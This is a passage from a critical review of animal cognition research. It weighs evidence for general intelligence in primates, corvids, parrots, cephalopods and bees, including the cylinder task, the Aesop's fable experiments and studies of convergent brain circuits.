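This is a problem for a single ranking with apes at the top, but less so for G. Macaques and baboons belong to two of the four lineages in which Reader and colleagues found high G, so they are among the monkeys most likely to perform as well as apes. Lemurs or marmosets would have made a more informative comparison. A handful of species is also too few to estimate a factor across species. In their reanalysis of seven primate species, Amici and colleagues found both a species factor and a domain-specific factor, each explaining about 17 per cent of the variance. Primates probably differ in both general and domain-specific abilities, and the balance depends on which species and tasks researchers choose.

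### Brain size and self-control

If G is real, it should have some basis in the brain. In Reader and colleagues' data, G increased with the neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (the outer layer of the mammalian brain) relative to the rest of the brain. The ratio and G shared 35 per cent of their variance, or 27 per cent after correcting for how closely related the species were. But G shared almost no variance with another common measure of relative neocortex size.

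In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tested the link with brain size far beyond primates, in *The evolution of self-control*. They gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species, as Beran (2015) describes in *The comparative science of "self-control"*. The first was the hiding task that infants fail by reaching for a toy in its old place, with food replacing the toy. In the second, the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and bumped into the wall.

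Absolute brain volume best predicted a species' success. Brain size relative to body size had no significant effect across all the species, and group size did not predict success strongly. But 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. So Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016). The table shows their results beside some of the 2014 results.

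| Species | Correct on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Gorilla | 94% | 490 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89 |
| Grey wolf | 77% | 127 |
| Western scrub jay | 77% | 2.9 |

Jackdaw brains are about a ninetieth the size of gorilla brains, but the jackdaws did slightly better than the gorillas. Among the ten bird species tested in the two studies, larger brains still went with higher scores. So brain size predicts performance within birds and within primates, but no single line fits both. The relationship may not hold for most mammals. *Self-control has a social role in primates* points out that in the 2014 data the relationship was significant for monkeys and apes but not for other mammals (p = 0.71).

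The cylinder task may also measure something other than self-control. An animal that has never encountered a transparent wall can't know that it will bump into one. The crows, ravens and jackdaws all had experience with transparent surfaces, whereas four of the seven bird species in the 2014 study improved from trial to trial, as if they were learning about the tube. Parrots are about as good as apes at waiting for a better reward, which takes more self-control than reaching around a tube. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises this possibility in its title. Even if inhibition contributes to many other abilities, one inhibition task is a narrow proxy for G.

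### Counting neurons

A larger brain doesn't necessarily contain more neurons, and birds pack theirs very densely. Kabadayi and colleagues suggested that neuron number, unlike brain size, might explain why crows and apes perform alike. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel goes further, arguing that species with similar numbers of neurons in the forebrain should have similar cognitive abilities. In 2023 she applied this argument to neuron numbers estimated from fossil skulls and proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* shared important cognitive features with monkeys and apes.

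Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, reply that neuron counts correlate with some abilities, but too noisily to infer behaviour from them. Reliable counts exist for a limited number of species, and Caspar and colleagues know of only one study that has combined measured counts with a correction for relatedness. It found that bird species with more neurons invent more new ways of feeding in the wild, but no one has yet shown that this extends to other animals or other abilities. Comparisons within species are no clearer. Guppies bred for larger brains have more neurons and perform better, but laboratory mice with more neurons do not perform better.

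Caspar and colleagues also argue that many of a larger animal's forebrain neurons may serve the demands of its bigger body, because neuron counts closely follow body size. Body mass explains about 90 per cent of the variation in forebrain neurons among primates and 88 per cent among parrots and songbirds. Even ravens and humans have roughly the number expected for their size within their own groups. This explanation is plausible, but a gorilla's extra neurons could help it both to control its body and to solve problems, so the correlation with body mass doesn't show that they add nothing to its intelligence. Caspar and colleagues had earlier cited whales as evidence against neuron counts, because whales apparently had more cortical neurons than humans without being cleverer. They have now withdrawn that argument because a new count in a minke whale suggests that the old figures were much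 too high.

### A factor without a mechanism

Even if G is real and is associated with larger brains or more neurons, it might not explain anything. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait, so we can't draw conclusions from it about how minds work or how they evolved. On this view, it is circular to say that chimpanzees solve more kinds of problem because they have more G, since G is only a summary of the problems they solve.

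Better hands and eyes could produce G in this analysis even if no species had become better at reasoning. A monkey with nimble fingers can probe for grubs and handle sticks, and it will stumble on new techniques more often than a clumsy one. A monkey with sharp eyes can follow what its companions do and notice when they look away. If some lineages evolved both, their scores for tool use, foraging, innovation, social learning and deception would all increase. Reader and colleagues acknowledge that larger brains may bring motor and visual improvements that help across many domains.

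Deaner and colleagues considered whether manual skill or eyesight could explain the laboratory results. Manual skill was strongly related to their overall ranking, but in most of the tasks an animal only had to uncover a food well, and nearly every animal mastered this before the test began. Macaques see about as well as apes but still scored lower. These are good answers for the difference between apes and monkeys, but they are less convincing for lemurs and their relatives, which have poorer eyesight and took only visual tests. No one has checked whether they would catch up if the problems involved smells.

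Deaner and colleagues also mention that apes might have several separate abilities that all happened to improve in the same lineages. No comparison of species averages can exclude this explanation. They propose looking at individuals, because if the same chimpanzees excel at everything, a shared ability is more likely. But as the evidence on g shows, the results for chimpanzees conflict, and mutualism could produce the same pattern from separate abilities. A better test would start from a proposed mechanism. For example, researchers could measure how many items each species can hold in working memory, then see whether that number predicts performance on quite different tasks after allowing for eyesight, dexterity and diet. Burkart and colleagues, whose review Shuker and colleagues were criticising, likewise say that interpreting a statistical factor as general intelligence needs validation,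 particularly in primates.

G is still useful as a description. For the behaviours that Reader and colleagues counted, the data rule out the pattern in the invented table, where a species that excelled at one thing was poor at the rest. A theory of primate evolution has to account for the absence of that pattern, whether or not G corresponds to a mechanism.

### What a smooth line would show about tempo

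Shultz and Dunbar conclude from their results that primate cognition evolved along a continuum. Even if G rises smoothly with brain size across living species, that would not show that it grew steadily over time, because the comparison includes no dates. Suppose G rises by one unit whenever brain volume doubles. One lineage might have doubled its brain volume over ten million years and another over 200,000. Both would now fall on the same line of G against brain size, although general ability grew 50 times as fast in the second.

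A smooth line could count against a threshold effect at some critical brain size, but only within the range of sizes that living species have, and no living primate has a brain between a gorilla's and a human's in size. The scores could also hide a threshold. Rankings discard the size of the gaps between genera. Four genera with abilities of 10, 11, 12 and 100 rank in the same order as four with abilities of 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the order alone can't reveal that one genus made a leap. Factor scores preserve some information about distance, but one unit of G is a standard deviation in a particular sample of species, and nobody knows whether equal steps in G are equal steps in ability.

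On the cylinder task, crows and ravens score far above the primate trend line for their brain size, so something besides brain volume must separate them from primates, perhaps neuron density, wiring or familiarity with transparent tubes. A similar gap between two closely related groups would suggest that brain organisation changed after they split, though the change could have taken a thousand years or several million.

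Fossil skulls can be dated, and their volume gives a fair estimate of brain size, but brain size is a weak guide to ability. According to Lefebvre, after correction for relatedness, brain size explains only 13 to 18 per cent of the variance in primates' rates of innovation, tool use and social learning. A sudden increase in skull volume would therefore be poor evidence of a sudden increase in G, and a long period without growth would not show that G had stayed the same.

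## Similar abilities in crows, parrots and apes

Crows, parrots and apes have brains of very different sizes and layouts, but they solve many of the same problems. In 2004 Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton proposed that corvids (the family that includes crows, ravens and jays) and primates separately evolved the same set of mental tools because they faced similar social and ecological pressures. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) lists these tools as causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination and planning in its summary of the proposal. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) also includes parrots. It cites two reviews, one covering eight kinds of ability and the other 28, which found that corvids, parrots and primates perform about equally well.

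If every lineage that has any of the four abilities has all of them, the abilities probably share a mechanism or depend on one another. Otherwise, they are more likely to be separate. The evidence that they form a set is patchy because it comes from many species. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* attributes planning to jays, abstract concepts to African grey parrots, and tool use to New Caledonian crows and several others. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* describes the resulting objection that many of these abilities could be domain-specific, since researchers have mostly studied tool use in a species that uses tools and food storing in a species that hides food.

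### Causal reasoning and flexibility

The usual test of causal reasoning comes from Aesop's fable of the crow that raised the water in a pitcher by dropping stones into it. Food floats out of reach in a tube of water, and the bird can raise it by dropping in objects. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, gave this task to New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild. As a control, they offered a second tube full of sand, where stones have no effect. The crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a high water level to a low one. They failed when they had to take the width of the tube into account, and when they were given a U-tube, in which a stone dropped into one tube raises the food in another through a hidden connection.

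The simpler explanation is that the birds respond to feedback. Each stone brings the food a little closer, and a bird that repeats whatever has this effect will soon look as if it understands water. In the U-tube task, the food also rises with each correct stone, so a bird guided by feedback alone should learn it. The crows' failure therefore suggested that they needed to see how the stone could move the food. But Logan, Jelbert and colleagues (2014), in *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances*, reported the first success by any non-human animal on a U-tube, which makes feedback plausible again. *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* describes a better test, in which the feedback is removed. Children still succeed, but it is unclear whether birds would. The preference for sinking objects is also weaker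 evidence than it looks, because according to *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, crows' choices, unlike children's, depend partly on which objects they already liked.

Flexibility here means applying something learned in one situation to a new one. New Caledonian crows that have learned to get food by pressing a platform with their beaks will sometimes drop a stone onto the platform when they can't reach it. A crow that understood why the platform collapses should choose heavy objects over light ones, but *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?* reports that the crows ignored weight. They may have been trying to reach the platform with the stone and dropped it when it proved too short. Or they may have learned that touching the platform with their beaks brings food, and then tried touching it with other objects. The second explanation would still count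 as flexibility, but neither requires an understanding of force.

The kea of New Zealand is the best case among parrots. Güntürkün and colleagues report that keas make statistical inferences by combining relative quantities with physical and social information. This looks like integration, because the bird has to apply several kinds of knowledge to one decision.

### Imagination and planning

Imagination includes working out what another animal knows. In an experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, Emery and Clayton let scrub jays hide food either alone or while another jay watched. The jays that had been watched later moved their food to new places, but only if they had stolen from other jays before. The hypothetical jay that could suddenly combine its knowledge of food stores with its knowledge of rivals would behave in much the same way. The jays might instead have learned from experience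 that food hidden in front of others tends to disappear, but this explanation fits the result less well than the critics' explanations fit the stone-dropping experiments. A jay would learn this by losing food, and the jays that moved their food differed from the others in having stolen it.

The best-known evidence for planning comes from ravens. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens would turn down a small immediate reward for a tool or a token, which they used or traded for a larger reward the next day. But if the ravens had already got food with the tool and the token many times, the objects may have become attractive in themselves. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argues that researchers dismiss associative learning too readily. He points out that artificial systems that learn by association can beat people at chess, and he used a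 model of such learning to simulate both the raven experiment and an earlier one with apes. In *Great apes can defer exchange*, chimpanzees and orangutans picked out an object and traded it for food after a long delay, but after so much training, they too may have picked it because of its past rewards.

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) describe an experiment that crows could not pass by always taking their favourite object. The crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The right object depended on which apparatus they had seen. The crows succeeded, but they could have done so by remembering the apparatus and choosing the object that had worked with it before, without picturing the future. Researchers still disagree about whether the experiment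 demonstrates planning. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* found no comparable experiment on parrots by 2022. The closest was a test in which six of eight Goffin's cockatoos held on to a stick between uses.

If associative learning explains the results with stones, food stores and tokens, as the critics argue, then crows and apes share a learning process that works on many kinds of problem, which would itself be a domain-general ability. Pigeons have it too, but Güntürkün and colleagues report that they need more trials than corvids to learn an association, need more examples to learn an abstract rule, and have more trouble applying what they know to new stimuli. These are differences of degree, and they don't suggest that pigeons lack some components of general intelligence.

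### A test battery made for apes

Testing one species on a wide range of tasks avoids the need to assemble a toolkit from many species. Pika, Sima and colleagues did this with eight hand-raised ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). They adapted the test battery that Herrmann's team had designed for apes and children, and tested the ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old. One bird stopped taking part during the second round.

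Nine of the 15 tasks were physical. In one, the experimenter hid food under one of three cups on a tray and then rotated the tray. In another, the raven had to choose between two closed cups after hearing one rattle. The six social tasks included following a person's gaze and finding food by watching someone try to reach it. The ravens chose by pointing or pecking with their beaks.

The ravens did about equally well on the social and physical tasks, although Pika and colleagues had expected them to do better on the social ones because ravens live in complicated societies. The birds were best at comparing quantities and worst at spatial tasks. Pika and colleagues also compared them with the chimpanzees and orangutans that Herrmann's team had tested. The table converts the estimates from Pika and colleagues' statistical model into the apes' odds of a right choice divided by the ravens' odds.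 Odds are the chance of a right choice divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a value of 2 means that the apes' odds were twice the ravens'.

| Kind of task | Chimpanzees' odds relative to ravens' | Orangutans' odds relative to ravens' |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Communication | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Causality | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Quantities | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Reading intentions | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The apes' estimated odds were higher than the ravens' in every row, although the team concludes that ravens are on a par with apes except on spatial tasks. With only eight ravens, the smaller gaps are very uncertain. For causality, the confidence interval for chimpanzees runs from 0.9 to 2.5 times the ravens' odds, so the two species could be equal or chimpanzees could have a considerable advantage. The claim that the gap varies between kinds of task is also uncertain, because the test for it gave P =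 0.059, which the team calls significant despite using a threshold of 0.05. The species did not differ significantly on the three tasks where the chance level is unknown (social learning, gaze following and getting a person's attention).

Even a true tie would be hard to interpret. Long-tailed macaques and baboons also did about as well as apes on this battery, so it may not be sensitive enough to separate these species. Four parrot species scored at chance on every kind of task, although parrots do very well in other experiments. Pika and colleagues suggest that this could reflect how well the birds knew the experimenters. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, but no one who tested the parrots had raised them. If familiarity matters that much, the battery measures more than intelligence. The ravens' low spatial scores are also odd, because wild ravens depend on remembering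 where they hid food. The team suspects that the birds may have treated the experimenter as a competitor.

### The order in which abilities appear

The ravens' scores did not change detectably between 4 and 16 months, and Pika and colleagues describe their skills as fully developed at four months. This could mean that the abilities arrive together. But one person led the first two rounds and another led the last two, so the change of experimenter could have hidden a change with age. More importantly, much of a raven's development is over by four months, when testing began. Miller and colleagues reviewed 47 studies of corvid development and give these ages for ravens:

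| Age | New ability |
|---|---|
| 30 days | Looking back at a person or another raven after following its gaze |
| 47 days | Retrieving a partly hidden object |
| 54 days | Finding a fully hidden object; hiding food effectively |
| About 60 days | Following a person's gaze into the distance |
| 89 days | Finding an object after watching it move between hiding places |
| About 110 days | Finding an object after it has moved while out of sight |
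| About 6 months | Following a person's gaze around a barrier |

All but the last of these steps come before the age at which Pika and colleagues began testing. The abilities mostly appear one at a time, but the ability to find hidden objects appears together with effective food hiding, as it does in scrub jays. Ravens make the movements of hiding food before they can find a fully hidden object. Effective food hiding therefore seems to need both a motor routine and a memory for things out of sight, and it begins when that memory develops.

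The exact order is uncertain because the ages come from separate studies of between 4 and 18 birds. For example, ravens seem to start looking back after following a gaze a month before they can follow one. This may be because the study of looking back also used ravens as models, and young ravens respond more readily to other ravens than to people. The wider evidence is also thin. Of the 33 studies that examined how performance changed with age, 20 found improvement, but the median study had only 12 birds, and the review covers only 16 of the 139 corvid species. There is little developmental evidence on causal reasoning or planning, so no one knows whether the items in Emery and Clayton's toolkit appear together. Even if they did, this would not show that they had evolved together.

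### Whether tool use brings other abilities

Comparing closely related species can show whether a lineage that gains one skill gains others with it. *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* (Teschke, Wascher and colleagues, 2013) compared New Caledonian crows with carrion and hooded crows, which don't normally use tools. Each bird had to choose between two hooked canes, only one of which had food inside the hook and would bring it along when pulled. Five of the eight New Caledonian crows learned to choose correctly, and none of the seven other crows did. But the two groups did not differ in reversal learning or in how often they opened an unfamiliar box.

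On this evidence, tool use goes with an advantage only on tool problems, and even that advantage is uncertain. Most of the New Caledonian crows were wild-caught, whereas people had raised all the carrion crows by hand. The successful crows also had a limited grasp of the task. When Teschke and colleagues rearranged the canes and food in four new ways, no crow solved the first or the last arrangement. The team had earlier compared two species of Galápagos finch, one of which uses twigs to probe for insects. The tool user had no advantage, and the other species did as well or better on most of the physical tasks.

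The ability to use tools may have evolved before the habit of using them. Rooks don't use tools in the wild but do so in laboratories. Giri and Garcia‐Pelegrin (2025), in *Opportunistic Tool Use by Two Unexpected Corvid Species*, describe Sunda crows and house crows that spontaneously used a hooked stick to get food at Singapore Zoo. They suggest that the whole corvid family may share the underlying abilities and that species use them when their environment requires it.

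New Caledonian crows may differ from other members of the crow family mainly in how inclined they are to combine objects. According to Miller and colleagues, young ravens and young New Caledonian crows handle objects about equally often, but from six weeks after leaving the nest, the crows increasingly bring objects into contact with one another, while the ravens do so less and less. Young New Caledonian crows also develop tool use without anyone to copy. Other crows can acquire some of the skill through practice. *Stick dexterity in carrion crows* (Sugasawa 2025) discusses an experiment in which three carrion crows with no experience of tools learned to rake out food with a stick. Their movements became gradually more efficient over as many as 2,000 trials. A small, specific change, added to abilities that the whole family shares, could therefore produce a skill that looks like a major cognitive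 advance.

### Separately built brain circuits

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that chicks and mice build similar sensory circuits in a different order. Their study was one of three on the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, that *Science* published in February 2025. In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex, with neurons in six layers. Birds instead have a large mass of neurons called the dorsal ventricular ridge, and biologists disagreed for decades about how the two structures are related. As Quanta Magazine recounts, Harvey Karten argued in 1969 that the circuits were so alike that birds and mammals must have inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved separately.

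In the second study, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues identified the cell types in the bird pallium by the genes active in each cell, and compared them with those of lizards and mice. They found that birds and mammals have similar circuits made of different kinds of neuron. In birds, neurons that start in different regions of the embryo can also mature into the same type, so a neuron's place of origin doesn't determine what it becomes. The third study, led by Nikolai Hecker and Niklas Kempynck, used deep learning to compare DNA and found that chickens, mice and humans share some stretches that influence how these brain regions develop. So birds and mammals inherited some of the genetic instructions and their inhibitory neurons from a common ancestor, but evolved the complex circuits separately.

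The anatomy alone doesn't establish Quanta Magazine's conclusion that intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrates. The circuits are also found in chickens and mice, so they can't explain why crows and apes are unusual among birds and mammals. The circuits may be necessary for complex cognition, though many species may have them without developing much of it.

### Four shared features

Güntürkün and colleagues look for features more closely tied to cognition. They propose four that evolved separately in birds and mammals and may be hard to replace.

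Crows, parrots and apes all have a large number of associative neurons, which lie between the sensory and motor areas. Crows have about twice as many as ostriches, whose brains are two and a half times as big. The birds also have an area at the back of the forebrain, the nidopallium caudolaterale, that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is involved in almost every cognitive task. Neurons in both areas represent abstract rules and categories such as number. Both areas also receive a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger that provides feedback about successful actions and helps select relevant information.

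The fourth feature is how neurons hold information in working memory. In a single trial, neural activity comes in short bursts while the animal is remembering something, though it seems continuous when researchers average many trials. Fast gamma bursts occur as new information enters working memory, and slower beta bursts inhibit them. Researchers first described this pattern in the prefrontal cortex of primates and have since found strong evidence for it in the NCL of crows.

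These features could let birds and apes integrate information in similar ways. The NCL and the prefrontal cortex each connect with all the associative areas of the pallium and with those that prepare movements, so information about food, rivals and tools could be combined there. Working memory would keep it available, and dopamine would strengthen the combinations that led to a reward. But pigeons also have an NCL, and crocodiles have a miniature one. The area therefore probably existed long before crows or parrots, and the main change in corvids may have been the addition of many more neurons around it. This would fit the finding that pigeons learn the same kinds of thing as corvids but more slowly, and would mean that general ability grew gradually after the connections were in place.

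This interpretation is tentative, and Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative. They say researchers still need to compare the wiring of related species that differ greatly in ability, which would be a good test. Birds and mammals also differ in how the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, is connected. In mammals, it connects with the prefrontal cortex, and this link helps to store and retrieve memories. Birds have no such connection, yet some food-hiding birds have the best memories known among non-human animals.

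### One general intelligence or many embodied ones

Barton and Barrett reject the idea that birds and apes have converged on one general intelligence. They warn that similar behaviour can have different causes, and they deny that thinking can be separated from sensing and moving. In primates, for example, some of the brain areas that process vision also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so there is no clear boundary between seeing and thinking. If thinking depends this much on a particular body, crows and apes can't have the same intelligence in different bodies. They also argue that researchers find familiar abilities because those are the ones they look for. Categories such as planning and causal inference come from attempts to model human thought on computers, and may not be the right ones for a crow.

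Experiments with magic tricks provide some support. Monkeys' responses to sleight of hand depend partly on whether their species has opposable thumbs. Miller and colleagues report that very fast hand movements fool Eurasian jays, as they fool people. But the jays don't fall for the French drop, a trick that relies on the viewer's expectations about how hands work.

The best reply to Barton and Barrett is that birds and mammals share errors as well as successes. Two different mechanisms can easily produce the same right answer, but they are less likely to produce the same mistakes. Güntürkün and colleagues point out that corvids learn about hidden objects in the same stages as children and make the same errors on the way. Pigeons and monkeys both find two numbers harder to tell apart when they are close together. Information also fades from working memory in a very similar way in crows and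 primates.

But shared errors can also have different causes. Corvids and children, for example, both search for an object in its old hiding place. In an experiment that Miller and colleagues describe, Sarah Jelbert and colleagues took 14 New Caledonian crows that made this mistake and trained some to follow food in a moving human hand and the others to control their impulses. Only the crows trained to follow the food improved, whereas infants can improve just by having weights put on their arms. Crows and infants therefore seem to fail for different reasons, as Barton and Barrett would expect. The errors with numbers are more alike, but pigeons make them too, so we learn little from them about what crows and apes have in common.

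The recordings made during working memory tasks are stronger evidence, because they show similar activity in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) of birds and the prefrontal cortex of monkeys, which evolved separately. They support convergence on at least one mechanism. To show convergence on a general intelligence, researchers would also have to show that this mechanism contributes to causal reasoning, planning and the other abilities in both lineages. Lesion experiments already indicate that the NCL is involved in birds' working memory. Researchers could next temporarily silence the NCL in crows and the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, and test whether all these abilities decline together.

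## Partial sets of abilities in octopuses, cuttlefish and bees

Crows, parrots and apes are alike in their problem solving, but they also all live for many years, look after their young and form lasting bonds. Two abilities that occur together in all of them may depend on each other, or both may suit that way of life. Octopuses, cuttlefish and bees live very differently and are only very distantly related to vertebrates. If one of these animals has one ability but lacks another, the first doesn't require the second.

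### Patience and memory in cuttlefish

In the marshmallow test, a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues published a version for cuttlefish in 2021, which the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* describes. Six common cuttlefish could eat a piece of prawn at once or wait for a live grass shrimp, which they liked better. The delay started at 10 seconds and rose in steps of 10. All six waited, and their longest delays ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, according to *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*. Chimpanzees, crows and parrots can wait about as long, but rats, chickens and pigeons wait only a few seconds.

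A cuttlefish might ignore the prawn just because the shrimp holds its attention. To check this, the team trained the cuttlefish to recognize symbols on the chamber doors. According to ScienceAlert's *Cephalopods passed a cognitive test designed for human children*, a circle meant that the door would open at once, a triangle that it would open later, and a square that it would stay shut. The cuttlefish waited for a shrimp behind a triangle but not for one behind a square, so they weren't waiting just because the shrimp held their attention.

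The same six animals then took a reversal-learning test with a dark grey and a white marker. Those that learned faster had waited longer, which could mean that patience and learning share a mechanism. But with six animals, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant, so a study this small can detect only very strong relationships, and its estimates of their strength will tend to be too high. Two more cuttlefish refused to take part, which may have skewed the sample towards cooperative animals.

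Schnell suggests in *Clever cuttlefish show advanced self-control like chimps and crows* (The Conversation) that cuttlefish's patience comes from hunting. Cuttlefish stay motionless and camouflaged for long periods, then feed briefly in the open, where predators can see them. Waiting for better prey gets them more from each risky outing. If this is right, their self-control could be domain-specific, serving little besides foraging. Nobody has tested whether cuttlefish are as patient in tasks that don't involve prey.

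Cuttlefish also remember meals well. In the training for *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, they learned that their favourite prey returned to one place after three hours and a less preferred prey returned to another after one hour. In *Cuttlefish retrieve whether they smelt or saw a previously encountered item*, Billard, Clayton and Jozet-Alves (2020) tested source memory, which is memory of how one acquired information. They taught nine cuttlefish to approach one panel after seeing a crab in a glass tube, another after smelling crab in the water, and a third after neither. The animals took 56 trials on average to reach eight correct choices out of ten.

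The team then delayed the choice and offered only the "see" and "smell" panels. All nine cuttlefish chose correctly after one hour, and eight did after three. But they had apparently learned about crabs rather than about seeing and smelling in general. When the team replaced the crab with a shrimp, only five chose correctly after one hour and three after three hours, which is no better than guessing.

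In a second experiment, Billard and colleagues trained six cuttlefish with crabs, shrimp and fish, then tested them with an unfamiliar item, such as a mussel. All six passed with no delay, as did all five tested after a three-hour delay. Five animals that were guessing would all choose correctly about 3 per cent of the time. Varied training seems to have helped the animals learn a general rule, but five of the six had also taken part in the first experiment, so extra practice may have contributed.

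Billard and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the cuttlefish may have retained a trace of the last sensation and chosen the panel that went with it, without recalling the event. They propose a test in which a cuttlefish sees one item and smells another, each in a different setting, and is then asked about one of the two. A trace of the most recent sensation would not be enough to pass.

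### Problem solving in octopuses

Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or Push?*, taught seven wild-caught octopuses to open an L-shaped container with shrimp inside. The researchers then put one leg of the L through a tight hole in a partition, so an octopus had to bring the container through to its own side before opening it. Octopuses instinctively pull hard on whatever they grab, but pulling alone jammed the container, so they had to loosen their grip slightly and lever it round the corner.

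All seven learned to do this. The team then replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, turned the container upside down, and finally presented it in four orientations at random. Each change slowed some animals, but five of the seven reached 80 per cent success on their first day with the upside-down container, and six did so on their first day with random orientations. They did about as well with the two new orientations as with the two they had practised.

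The octopuses could therefore transfer a skill, but only to the same container in a new position. In *Grow Smart and Die Young*, Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues go too far in calling the results incompatible with trial and error, because Richter and colleagues themselves think the animals very likely fell back on trial and error when the orientation became unpredictable. An octopus that tries levering in every direction will do equally well with all four orientations without any idea of the container's shape.

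Individual octopuses were also good at different parts of the problem. One needed 4 days to learn to open the container and 24 to get it through the hole. Another needed 16 days for the first task but no more than 7 for the second.

Dissegna, Borrelli and colleagues (2023), in *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance*, looked for individual differences among 54 octopuses. Their 28 measures formed four components: learning from another octopus, learning alone, settling into captivity, and attraction to new objects. Together these explained 58 per cent of the variance. The components may not reflect separate abilities, because each test supplied several measures, such as the times an octopus took to approach, touch and open the same box. Measures from one test would tend to correlate anyway.

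Octopuses that quickly learned to avoid a ball paired with a mild electric shock were also quicker to open a puzzle box containing a crab. One learning ability may help with both of these very different tests, though the team examined many such relationships and the evidence for this one was not especially strong (p = 0.021). Whether an octopus passes a test also depends partly on its temperament. Octopuses that were more attracted to new objects approached the box sooner and were more likely to open it, but they didn't open it any faster.

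### A flexible mind in a short life

Many theories connect intelligence with a long life. A large brain takes time and energy to grow, and a long-lived animal has more years to benefit from what it learns. Other theories connect intelligence with social life. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, animals became clever because they had to cooperate with and deceive one another. Burkart and colleagues favour the cultural intelligence hypothesis, according to which general ability benefits animals when their young can learn useful skills from others.

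Octopuses fit none of these theories. Amodio and colleagues put the lifespan of cephalopods at six months to two years, compared with more than 15 years for corvids and more than 40 for apes. Cephalopods don't raise their young, and many die after breeding once. Most octopuses live alone, and cannibalism is common among cephalopods.

Amodio and colleagues propose that the loss of the external shell explains both the short life and the intelligence. About 275 million years ago, the ancestors of cuttlefish and squid enclosed their shells inside their bodies, and the ancestors of octopuses lost theirs. Without external shells, the animals could live in new habitats but were exposed to predators. An animal likely to be eaten soon does best to breed early, and also benefits from flexible ways of hiding, escaping and finding food. The proposal is plausible but hard to test, because the nautilus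 is the only living cephalopod with an external shell and it differs from octopuses in many other ways.

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested a related idea on 79 cephalopod species. In their mathematical model, a bigger brain uses more energy but lets an animal store more useful knowledge, which it can gain alone or from others. Under most conditions, the simulated animals learn mainly by themselves, and the amount of food their knowledge brings in limits their brain size. The model therefore predicts larger brains in rich, complicated habitats but not in more sociable species.

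Consistent with this, species that live on or near the seafloor have larger brains for their body size than species of the open water. Sociable species have, if anything, slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, although the uncertainty range includes zero difference. Basava and colleagues stress that these are only correlations.

Octopuses solve problems flexibly despite having short lives and little social contact, which is good evidence that this ability doesn't require a long life or a rich social life. They are weaker evidence that broad general intelligence can develop without these conditions, because most of the problems they have solved involve getting food out of something, much as they get clams out of shells in the wild. Long life and social learning may still explain how apes and crows extended their abilities to so many kinds of problem.

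### What bees learn alone and from others

The widest transfer of learning in an insect comes from a 2001 experiment by Martin Giurfa and colleagues. They trained honeybees to fly past a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees went on to match striped patterns that were new to them, and bees trained with smells could match colours. The old and new problems had only the relation of sameness in common. A bee could succeed without a concept of sameness by choosing whatever feels familiar, but that rule would still be domain-general because it works for colours, patterns and smells.

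Bumblebees can also learn from one another. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning* (Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues, 2023), bees could open a box with a single push in either of two ways, and they adopted the method a trained bee used. Some bees learned to open the box alone, but they became less proficient than those that learned from a trained bee. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) used a harder box. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push a red tab to reach sugar water.

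No bee in three colonies opened the harder box alone, despite 36 hours of access over 12 days in two colonies and 72 hours over 24 days in the third. Even the demonstrators were hard to train. They readily learned to push the red tab but wouldn't touch the blue one until the team put a temporary reward under it. But 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence after foraging beside a demonstrator for at most 13 hours, without ever getting a reward for the blue tab.

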